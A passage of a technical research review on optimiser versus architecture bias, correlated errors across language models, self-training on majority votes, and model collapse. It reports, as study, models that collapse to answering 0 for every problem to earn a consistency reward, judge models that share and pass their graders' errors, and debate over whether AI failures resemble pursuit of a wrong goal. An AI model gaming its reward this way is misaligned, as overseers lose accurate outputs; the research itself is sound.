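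Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further and trained networks with several methods that use no gradients. The simplest was guess and check, the random search for fitting weights mentioned earlier. On training sets small enough for these methods to be practical, test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. They also showed that bad solutions exist by adding wrong answers to the loss, which made SGD fit 11 training examples while failing on five test examples. But ordinary training rarely ends at such solutions, and they concluded that random search rarely does either. Madhow and Wang (2026) support part of this argument in *Deep lifts*, where they prove that random weights which fit the data generalise well if a much smaller network could explain the same data.

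Teney and colleagues think random search works because of the architecture, specifically how the network turns weights into functions, rather than because of the loss. They therefore find the phrase "loss landscapes" slightly misleading. They could reproduce the result with squared error instead of cross-entropy, but not with their network that has no preference for simple functions.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) identified a flaw in the comparison with SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce very large outputs, so once a network classifies its training examples correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny and SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD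 averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard, smaller initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a ReLU layer by a positive constant does not change which class the network predicts.

They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. In this setting, then, SGD's bias toward some exact fits over others removed most of the errors that random selection leaves.

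Peleg and Hein next varied the size of the network to separate the effects of the architecture from those of the optimiser. They attribute a change to the architecture if it affects SGD and guess and check equally, and to the optimiser if it affects only SGD. Wider networks made SGD more accurate but left guess and check about the same, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Width also did not change the chance that random weights fit the training data. The wider networks trained with SGD had larger margins in the space of input images. Extra layers made guess and check less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same, so the harm from depth came from the architecture. The pattern held for three types of network on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

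The result for depth may not hold generally. Peleg and Hein expect deeper networks to do better with more data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* reports proofs that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, the setting of the earlier matrix completion example. In both studies, gradient descent gives wide networks some benefit that random search does not.

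### Training without random batches

A smaller change is to keep gradient descent but remove its randomness. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) compared SGD with full-batch training on CIFAR-10. With random changes to the images, such as cropping, full-batch training reached 95.67% accuracy with a ResNet-18, matching highly tuned SGD. The researchers also removed the remaining randomness by fixing ten altered copies of the data set in advance. SGD then reached 95.20%, and full-batch training with gradient clipping and an explicit regulariser reached 95.11%.

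Random batches are therefore not necessary for good generalisation. Chang and Khanna's analysis gives one possible reason. In their theory, adding random noise to the weights at each step only speeds up escape from unstable solutions and does not change which solutions are stable.

The way a network is optimised still affects its error. On the same fixed images, full-batch training that ran for longer without the regulariser reached 88.44% accuracy. The final recipe cut the error from 11.6% to 4.9% with the same data and architecture. The explicit regulariser may be supplying a bias that SGD has implicitly.

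### Why the results can all be right

Much of the disagreement comes from how many different functions fit the training data. Peleg and Hein used 16 images, which many functions fit, and SGD made about a fifth as many errors as random search. The earlier comparison of SGD with random sampling used 10,000 digits, which far fewer functions fit, and the error rates were similar. That study also used a Gaussian process in place of random networks, so the number of images is probably not the only reason for the difference. Guess and check cannot settle the matter on large data sets because it would need too many draws. If each network labelled images at random, finding one that fit 32 images would take about four billion draws, and each further image would double that number.

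The optimiser's effect on errors also depends on overparameterisation and stopping time. In the linear network, where one solution fits best, SGD and spectral gradient descent reach the same solution, and their errors differ only if training stops early. Training a language model on a large part of the internet usually stops before the model has learned every rare word, so SGD's slow progress on those words affects the finished model. When many solutions fit exactly, as in the task with seven sources, the difference can remain however long training continues.

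An optimiser's settings can matter as much as the choice of optimiser. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, changing only the starting weights moved SGD's accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning each optimiser separately, and even then it compares whole training recipes rather than optimisers alone.

Finally, most of these studies compare accuracy, which can stay the same while the mistakes change. If the digit and the extra pixel agree in every test image, a network that uses the digit and one that uses the pixel can get the same score, yet make different mistakes on images where the two disagree. Averaging accuracy over many runs does not solve this. If 2,000 networks are each wrong on 17% of the test images, they may all be wrong on the same images or each on different ones, and averaging their predictions would preserve only the mistakes that most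 of them share.

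## Whether separately trained models make the same mistakes

If training biases every run towards the same errors, separately trained models should fail on the same inputs. To test this, researchers compare the models' mistakes input by input. They then have to decide how much overlap to expect between unrelated models.

### Error consistency

Two accurate models agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. Let c_obs be the share of inputs on which the two models are both right or both wrong. If their mistakes were independent and their accuracies were p1 and p2, this share would be

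c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

Error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

which is 0 for chance overlap and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same inputs.

Suppose two models each misclassify 10 of 100 images. If their mistakes were independent, they would share one on average, and the expected agreement c_exp is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If both are in fact wrong on 6 images, both are right on 86, so the observed agreement c_obs is 0.92 and the error consistency κ is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56.

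When the two models are runs of the same training recipe, the overlap also estimates the squared average error. If a fraction e of runs misclassify an image, that image adds e² to the squared average error and e(1 − e) to the variance. Two independent runs both misclassify it with probability e², which equals its contribution to the squared average error. In the example, six of each model's ten mistakes are shared, so about 60% of the error comes from the squared average error and 40% from the variance.

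A high κ does not reveal its cause, because some images are hard for any method.

### Image networks

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different starting weights and random batches. At several points in training, they recorded what share of the copies classified each image correctly. After the first few epochs, nearly all copies were right on some images and nearly all were wrong on the rest, whereas the shares would have clustered around the average accuracy if the copies had learned independently. As training continued, the copies learned the remaining images in much the same order. When the copies misclassified an image, they mostly gave it the same wrong label.

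Networks learned images in a similar order even when the optimiser, starting weights, batch size or activation function changed. Changing the training images also made little difference. Hacohen and colleagues split the training set into parts and trained a group of networks on each, and the groups learned the test images in almost the same order. Different architectures also learned in similar orders. The stronger networks first learned the images that the weaker ones could learn, then learned others.

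Hacohen and colleagues attribute this common order to the combination of neural networks and natural data. On some artificial image sets, every copy of a network learned the task, but each learned the examples in a different order. Copies also memorised randomly shuffled labels in different orders, so gradient descent does not produce a common order on every dataset. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned a standard image set in an order that had only a low correlation with that of the networks, so the data alone does not determine the order either.

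Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with human observers on altered images, such as outlines, silhouettes and objects with the texture of something else. The highest consistency, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in both depth and wiring. On the images with swapped textures, ResNet-50 had a consistency of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, but only 0.068 with people, whose consistency with one another was 0.331.

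The human results make it unlikely that the networks agreed only because some images are hard for everyone. But all sixteen networks learned from ImageNet, so their shared mistakes could come from those photographs as easily as from their design or training.

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) also compares networks' predictions throughout training. It describes a network at each moment by the probabilities the network gives to every class for every image, which makes the network a point in a space with roughly a million to a hundred million dimensions. Networks with different architectures, sizes, optimisers and starting weights all stayed close to one surface with very few dimensions.

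A common surface is weaker evidence than common mistakes, because two networks can end at different points on it. The surface also may not come from the optimiser. A follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), argues from linear networks, whose training is easier to analyse, that the surface has few dimensions because the task has few dimensions.

Models trained separately with the same recipe differ slightly in test accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) argues that most of this variation is noise from the limited size of the test set, and that the models differ little in accuracy on the full distribution the test images are drawn from.

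The proof assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among images that 80% of runs label as cats, about 80% are cats. Suppose there are two classes, a share q of runs assign an image to class 1, and the image belongs to class 1 with probability q. A single run is then wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance between runs is q(1 − q), half of that. If runs are wrong on 10% of images, the variance per image averages 0.05. On a test set of 10,000 images, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is then about 0.22 percentage points, even if every run is equally good.

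The other half of the error is average error, so in this calculation a second run repeats half of the first run's mistakes. The result is therefore compatible with those of Hacohen and colleagues. It is mainly a reason not to choose the run with the best test score and expect it to remain the best on new images.

### Language models

Few organisations can afford to train a large language model many times, so researchers have compared models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models that answered 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choices among the wrong options. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042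 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

Models with a common origin agreed more often. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a base architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a developer with 6.6 points more. Some models may have a common origin that hasn't been disclosed. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

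More accurate models also agreed more. The HELM regression predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend with an extended form of error consistency, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models give to each option. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. The chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52, because independent models would spread the remaining 0.3 evenly over the three wrong options. If the observed agreement is 0.76, the score is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

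Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, comparing each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had higher similarity scores on both sets of questions tested. Similarity was only slightly greater on hard questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Preliminary results for Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse.

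Shared errors matter when one model grades another, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark a wrong answer as right. In one test, Goel and colleagues had the largest Qwen2.5 model judge answers without access to the solutions. It accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small model's 41%.

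### What counts as too much agreement

Both studies compare agreement with the rate expected if models chose evenly among the wrong options, which is easy to exceed. Some wrong options are usually more plausible than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may prefer the ones closest to the truth. A mistake in the answer key would also raise measured agreement, since two good models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on the baseline, models and questions the researchers choose.

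*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. Each model answers every question five times, and the expected agreement between two models on a question depends on how often the other models' wrong answers coincide. This accounts for tempting wrong options, but it also subtracts mistakes that nearly all models make, which a shared bias in training would produce. The baseline is therefore better suited to finding unusually similar pairs than to measuring how much all models have in common.

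The format of a test can also create shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined whether models that answer one question correctly also tend to answer certain others correctly, using 24 models. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for particular answer letters. When the options were reordered, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. It depended mostly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller effect remained without it.

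Models' errors can also correlate because a study subtracts the same reference value from every model's answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 or 0, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between different models' errors. Unrelated forecasts could produce correlations this high, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities that are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's probabilities have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86. The high correlations therefore don't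 show on their own that the three models make similar forecasts.

The same caution applies to a résumé-screening test by Kim and colleagues. They had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. Between models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation must come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person scores a résumé too low, every model will appear to score it too high.

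A simulation of hiring avoids this problem because it compares only the models' rankings. Each firm interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all firms used the same model for the same job, the figure would be 75%. Some rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% may include correct rejections. In a further simulation where each firm could hire only one person, firms did best with the latest models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

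### Shared data or shared optimisation

Models from different companies could make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) argues this from 12,000 answers about the world's writing systems. Four model families overstated and understated the same features, such as how far a script represents sounds. The paper identifies web text as the one thing the models have in common.

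*The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping data, training on human feedback and the transformer architecture as possible causes of similar errors. Developers also use much the same pretraining loss and often similar optimisers. Comparisons of finished commercial models cannot separate these causes. A better test would be to train one group of models on different text with the same optimiser and another on the same text with different optimisers, then compare how many wrong answers pairs of models share in each group.

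In the closest evidence, Hacohen and colleagues found that image networks learned examples in a common order even when the optimiser changed, but that this order disappeared on some artificial data. This suggests that shared mistakes come mainly from the data in combination with the network. The optimiser could still have an effect, because learning order on ordinary images is a coarse measure. In the earlier experiment with digits and an extra pixel, networks trained with SGD and Muon differed mainly on images where the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, and standard test sets may contain few such images.

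### Variation between answers from one model

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Hägele and colleagues studied how much this contributes to their errors, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all available in the summer of 2025. They defined error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error, both summed over questions. In a simple version for a yes-or-no question, error-incoherence is 1 − e, where e is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. It is 0.1 for a model that is wrong 90% of the time and 0.8 for one that is wrong 20% of the time. The main results for multiple-choice questions used a version based on cross-entropy, and other versions gave similar results.

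Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For programming, Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence by comparing which automatic tests each attempt passed, and reasoning length by counting the model's actions. Since models reason for longer on harder questions, difficulty could explain the trend, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and it reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

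Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. In another experiment, small transformers learned to imitate an optimiser descending a simple quadratic loss, and larger ones reduced their average error faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails at hard tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

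The blogger RobertM (2026) criticised this conclusion in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that readers would confuse it with the ordinary meaning. A model with a tiny average error and a somewhat larger variance counts as highly incoherent, but he saw no reason to be reassured about its goals. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that such a model would be safer, unless it was trained on a badly chosen goal, because any bad behaviour would be less consistent between copies and over time. He also agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it to say that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number.

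*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of longer and shorter reasoning. For many questions, a long argument may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one. Longer reasoning would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, not because of a tendency in the models. This is a reasonable objection to the causal claim, but length and incoherence are still correlated.

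The main limitation here is that Hägele and colleagues did not retrain any of the language models. Suppose a model is trained three times, and each resulting model always gives one wrong answer to a question, but a different one from the other two. Each model has an incoherence of 0, although much of the error is variance between training runs. If all three models instead answered correctly half the time and chose the same wrong option the other half, each would have high incoherence even though every training run reproduced the same flaw.

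Repeated answers from one model can also share many errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had agents based on the same model answer 50 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.68. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to only about 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or 1.4, independent forecasters. The correlation ranged from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. A retrained Mistral model might repeat the same errors or make different ones just as consistently.

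## What happens when models learn from their own outputs or from learned scores

When the training labels are fixed, gradient descent has no information about a model's average error, so it cannot train the model toward that error. But in self-training, developers have the model answer questions and turn its answers into a training target, so the mistakes it makes most often can become part of what it learns.

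### Majority voting

A common target is the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time. The majority of 25 independent samples is wrong if at least 13 of them are, and the probability of this is the sum of

C(25, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(25−k)

over k from 13 to 25, or about 85%. With 101 samples it is about 98%. If the model is wrong only 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is wrong about 15% of the time, and more samples reduce this further. Textbook accounts such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) usually state the favourable half of the result, that the majority is almost certain to be right if each sample is right more than half the time and there are enough samples.

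Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of the vote into two parts. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most probable answer. With two possible answers, the majority is wrong with probability

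B + (1 − 2B)·V.

In the first example B is 1 and V is 0.15, which gives 0.85. Drawing more samples shrinks V but does not affect B. B generally can't be determined without outside information, because a confidently wrong model produces the same lopsided votes as a confidently right one.

B differs from the average error, which is the fraction of the time a model is wrong. A large enough vote removes an average error of 0.4 but raises an average error of 0.6 almost to 1.

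Voting over a model's answers corrects errors that are scattered, but reinforces an error the model makes consistently. When there are more than two possible answers, a wrong answer only has to be the most common one to win the vote. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time. If it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over many samples will choose that wrong answer. If its errors are instead spread over 14 wrong answers at 5% each, the vote will choose the right one.

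Training on the vote makes its result permanent. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a reward. Here the reward is 1 for agreeing with the majority and 0 otherwise, and a penalty of strength β usually keeps the model close to its previous version. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the update that best balances this reward against the penalty multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If this factor is 2, a wrong answer that starts at 60% rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, and passes 99.9% after ten rounds. Actual updates go only part of the way each time.

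He and colleagues prove that the model converges on its initial majority answer, assuming that the majority never changes and that every update raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result. The first assumption can fail when the vote is close. In the example with 25 samples, the right answer wins about 15% of the first votes, and the reward then pushes the model towards it. Two training runs from the same model could therefore end with opposite answers, with each trained model giving its own answer almost every time.

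### Why accuracy can still rise

Self-training on majority votes has nevertheless produced large gains. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without using the answers. The model generated 64 responses to each question to determine the majority answer, then trained on 32 of them. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

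A model can achieve part of such a gain without correcting any of its beliefs. Suppose it gives the right answer 60% of the time on six two-choice questions and 20% of the time on four others. Its average accuracy is 44%. If training makes it always give the answer it already gives most often, its accuracy rises to 60%, although it now always gets the last four questions wrong.

He and colleagues observed this kind of change directly. They trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a reward for confident answers instead of a vote. In 22 cases, the training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Of the other three, two changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and one changed from right to wrong.

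This cannot be the whole explanation for TTRL. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of its initial majority votes. Training on one question must therefore have improved the answers to others. He et al. found such an effect even when the training target was mostly wrong. They trained the model on each of six problems where its most confident answers were usually incorrect, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

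Zuo and colleagues also point out that most rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong, because other wrong answers that differ from it correctly receive 0. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The most common answer made up 16.6% of responses on average, so most wrong answers did not match it.

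That figure makes the signal look better than it is. Suppose a model gives 20 answers to a question, of which three are 12, two are the right answer, 7, and the other 15 are wrong and all different. The answer 12 wins the vote, and 75% of the rewards are correct. But the only positive rewards go to 12, so training will make the model more likely to give that wrong answer to the question. The correct rewards can help only by making the 15 scattered answers rarer, or through what the model learns for other questions.

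Some of the gain may come from learning to finish answers, not from better mathematics. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, another Qwen model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, and the model may have been rambling or running out of space before training. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to a lack of prior knowledge.

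### Sharpening

A model cannot gain information about the world from its own answers, but *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how it can still improve. A model may give a good response a higher probability than any other and still rarely produce it. The paper defines sharpening as training that moves a model towards the responses it scores most highly. It mainly studies the simplest score, the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the whole response.

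Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Method A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete solution that uses it has a probability of 6%. Method B leads to one particular solution 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. If the model always chooses the most likely next step, it will start with A and miss its most likely solution, which it would find by comparing complete solutions.

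Sharpening and majority voting can entrench different answers, and neither procedure checks which answer is right. If all ten solutions by method A end with the same number, that number wins the vote with 60%, while sharpening favours method B's answer.

One algorithm that Huang and colleagues analyse draws many responses to each question, keeps the most likely one and trains the model to produce it. The number of samples required depends on the average of 1/p across questions, where p is the original model's probability of giving its most likely response. A response with a probability of 36% turns up about once in three draws, while one with a probability of one in a million takes about a million draws. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm limited to sampling responses from the original model and looking up their probabilities can avoid this dependence. Reinforcement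 learning can do better by exploring responses that the original model would rarely give.

The theory guarantees that training will find the most likely response, but only tests can show whether that response is good. In tests on seven models and six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 responses was often more accurate than choosing the most likely word at each step. Correct solutions to mathematics problems also tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. On tasks where the most likely response is a common misconception, this training would reinforce it.

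A related effect lets a model outperform the people it imitates. Suppose many chess players each choose the best move 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread over several other moves. A model that copies them perfectly also chooses the best move 60% of the time, but if it always plays its most probable move, it plays the best move every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training transformers on games by players rated no higher than 1,000. When the models mostly chose their most probable moves, they played at a rating of about 1,500.

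A model can surpass the players whose games it was trained on because they make different errors, and choosing the model's most probable move averages these out. If most players make the same mistake in a position, the model's most probable move is that mistake. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players, possibly because stronger players' errors vary less.

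### The same answer to every question

Long self-training can also produce errors the model did not make before. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority rewards and with rewards based on the true answers. On two of their three training sets, the model reached about the same peak accuracy on new problems with either reward. On the hardest set, DAPO (17,398 problems), accuracy with majority rewards peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The reward rose sharply at the same point, because the model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem.

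In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model worked out the correct answers to two science problems in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer to both. One problem was about preparing a sugar solution (68.4 grams), and the other was about the maximum speed of a wheel (τ0/k). Every sampled response ended in 0, so all of them received the full reward.

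This failure goes beyond the theorem of He and colleagues, because 0 was presumably not the model's initial majority answer to both problems. Any rule that always gives the same answer to the same question earns the maximum reward. Answering 0 to everything is the simplest such rule in that it does not depend on the question, so the implicit bias of training may help to select it. Nobody appears to have tested whether a different optimiser would select another rule.

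Shafayat and colleagues suggest that small datasets protect against this. With only 30 problems, the model soon answered each one consistently, and the reward then provided almost no further gradient. When there were thousands of problems, the model kept reaching ones it answered inconsistently, so the reward continued to provide a gradient and pushed the model towards a general way of making its answers agree.

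Several remedies delayed or prevented the collapse. Holding out 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers was enough to tell when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. Taking all the majority answers from the original model, rather than from the model in training, kept accuracy stable at a similar level. Setting the labels in advance this way stops the model from changing its own target, but does not correct the original model's consistent mistakes.

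He et al. compared five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, but the models failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short responses, since each added word lowers it. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings they found, training with majority voting as the reward failed after about 1,000 steps. The choice of reward therefore determined much of how the models failed, and tuning the training settings mainly changed when the failure appeared.

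Some newer methods treat close votes differently. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions, and uses other votes to rule out unlikely answers. The method of Wang and colleagues makes training more cautious when the vote is divided, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons. Such methods reduce the damage from V but not from B. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes addressing B by using external tools to check answers before the vote. A program that executes code or checks a proof is not biased toward the wrong answers the model gives most often.

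### Copying a copy

Self-distillation is a milder form of self-training, in which a new model learns from an earlier model's predictions on the training inputs. If the earlier model fits its data exactly, the new model may be identical to it. In the two-weight example at the start of this report, the model predicts 5, so a copy trained from zero on that prediction ends at the same weights, (1, 2). Repeated copying changes the model only if each round loses part of what the previous model learned.

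Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed regression with an explicit penalty on complicated functions. In a simple version with a fixed penalty λ, each round multiplies the part of the prediction in one mode by

s/(s + λ),

where s is large for modes that the penalty treats as simple. With λ = 1, a mode with s = 9 keeps 90% of its strength per round and one with s = 1 keeps 50%. After five rounds, 59% of the first remains and 3% of the second. If the weak modes contain mostly noise, the first few rounds improve predictions by reducing variance. Further rounds remove real structure too, and this error is the same in every run.

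Stopping training early has a similar effect, even when the loss has no penalty term. In the deep linear network with two modes of strengths 4 and 1, training until t = 2 captured over 99.9% of the strong mode and about 5% of the weak one. A second network trained for the same time on the first one's predictions learns the strong mode just as well. But its target for the weak mode is only 0.05, and by the same formula it reaches about 0.0012, barely above its starting value of 0.001. The first network would have learned the weak mode with more training, but the second can't get past 0.05 however long it trains.

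### Model collapse

Generative models can lose information even when each one fits its training data as well as possible, because the data are a finite sample. Suppose the first model fits a bell curve to 100 measurements by computing their mean and variance, and each later model does the same with 100 samples from the model before it. The variance of 100 samples around their own mean is on average 1% smaller than the variance of the curve they came from, because the sample mean lies closer to them than the true mean does. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

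A typical chain loses even more variance than the average, because random changes multiply from one generation to the next and a few chains that stay wide raise the average. The median chain keeps only about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100, the usual correction, keeps the expected variance constant, but the typical chain still narrows.

The mean drifts as well. If each chain starts with a variance of 1, the variance of the mean across separate chains grows to about 0.63 after 100 generations, which is exactly how much the expected variance within a chain has fallen. Averaging many chains would cancel the drift because its direction varies from chain to chain, but the narrowing would remain because it happens in almost every chain.

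Rare cases are especially likely to disappear when models learn from earlier models' outputs. If each model estimates probabilities only by counting how often each category appears in its training data, a category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from 100 samples. Once it is absent, every later model gives it a probability of zero.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that language models also deteriorated in this way. They fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. Quality declined over the generations, but much less when each generation also received 10% of the original data. They attribute the losses to finite samples, limits on what a model can represent, and imperfect training. Implicit bias is part of the third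 cause, but collapse can happen without it, as the bell curve example shows.

### How much real data limits the damage

The chain of bell curves discards the old data at every generation, whereas the internet mostly accumulates them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved that in linear regression this makes the difference between an error that keeps growing and one that stays bounded. The bell curve shows why. If every generation adds 100 new samples to all the previous ones, the new samples make up half the data in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on. Sampling error in generation t moves the mean by only 1/t as much as before, so its variance is at most

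(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/100 = (π²/6)/100,

or about 0.016, and the expected variance of the fitted curve never falls below about 98% of the original. They also trained language models and image generators on accumulated data and found that the errors stopped growing.

The drawback of this protection is that the training set grows with each generation. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) also limited each model to a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, and performance then declined, though gradually.

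The dispute since then is partly about what counts as collapse. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved for a regression model that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. This lasting gap from what real data alone would achieve is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that the error does not grow without limit. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions rely on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all real data.

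The effect of training on a model's own outputs also depends on how the model chooses them. In the earlier example, it rains on 75% of days and nothing predicts which days. A model that labels each new day with the more likely outcome always writes "rain". If its labels double the size of the dataset, the share of rain rises to 87.5%, and another doubling raises it to about 94%. A model that instead labels each day "rain" with 75% probability keeps the share near 75%.

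Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general version of this. If a model's outputs resemble its training data closely enough, feedback amplifies a bias only to a limited degree. Suppose people produce half of all new data, and each model outputs a class 2 percentage points more often than it appears in the training data. The class's share of the data then levels off 2 points above its share in the human data, and its share of the model's outputs levels off 4 points above. Taori and Hashimoto connect this stability to the distributional generalisation that Nakkiran and Bansal observed. A classifier that copies the proportions of its training labels loses some accuracy but distorts the next model's data less.

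Models also affect what people do, and therefore what data developers later collect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of a recommendation system that changes its users' behaviour. Such a system partly creates the pattern it next trains on, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that the pattern existed before.

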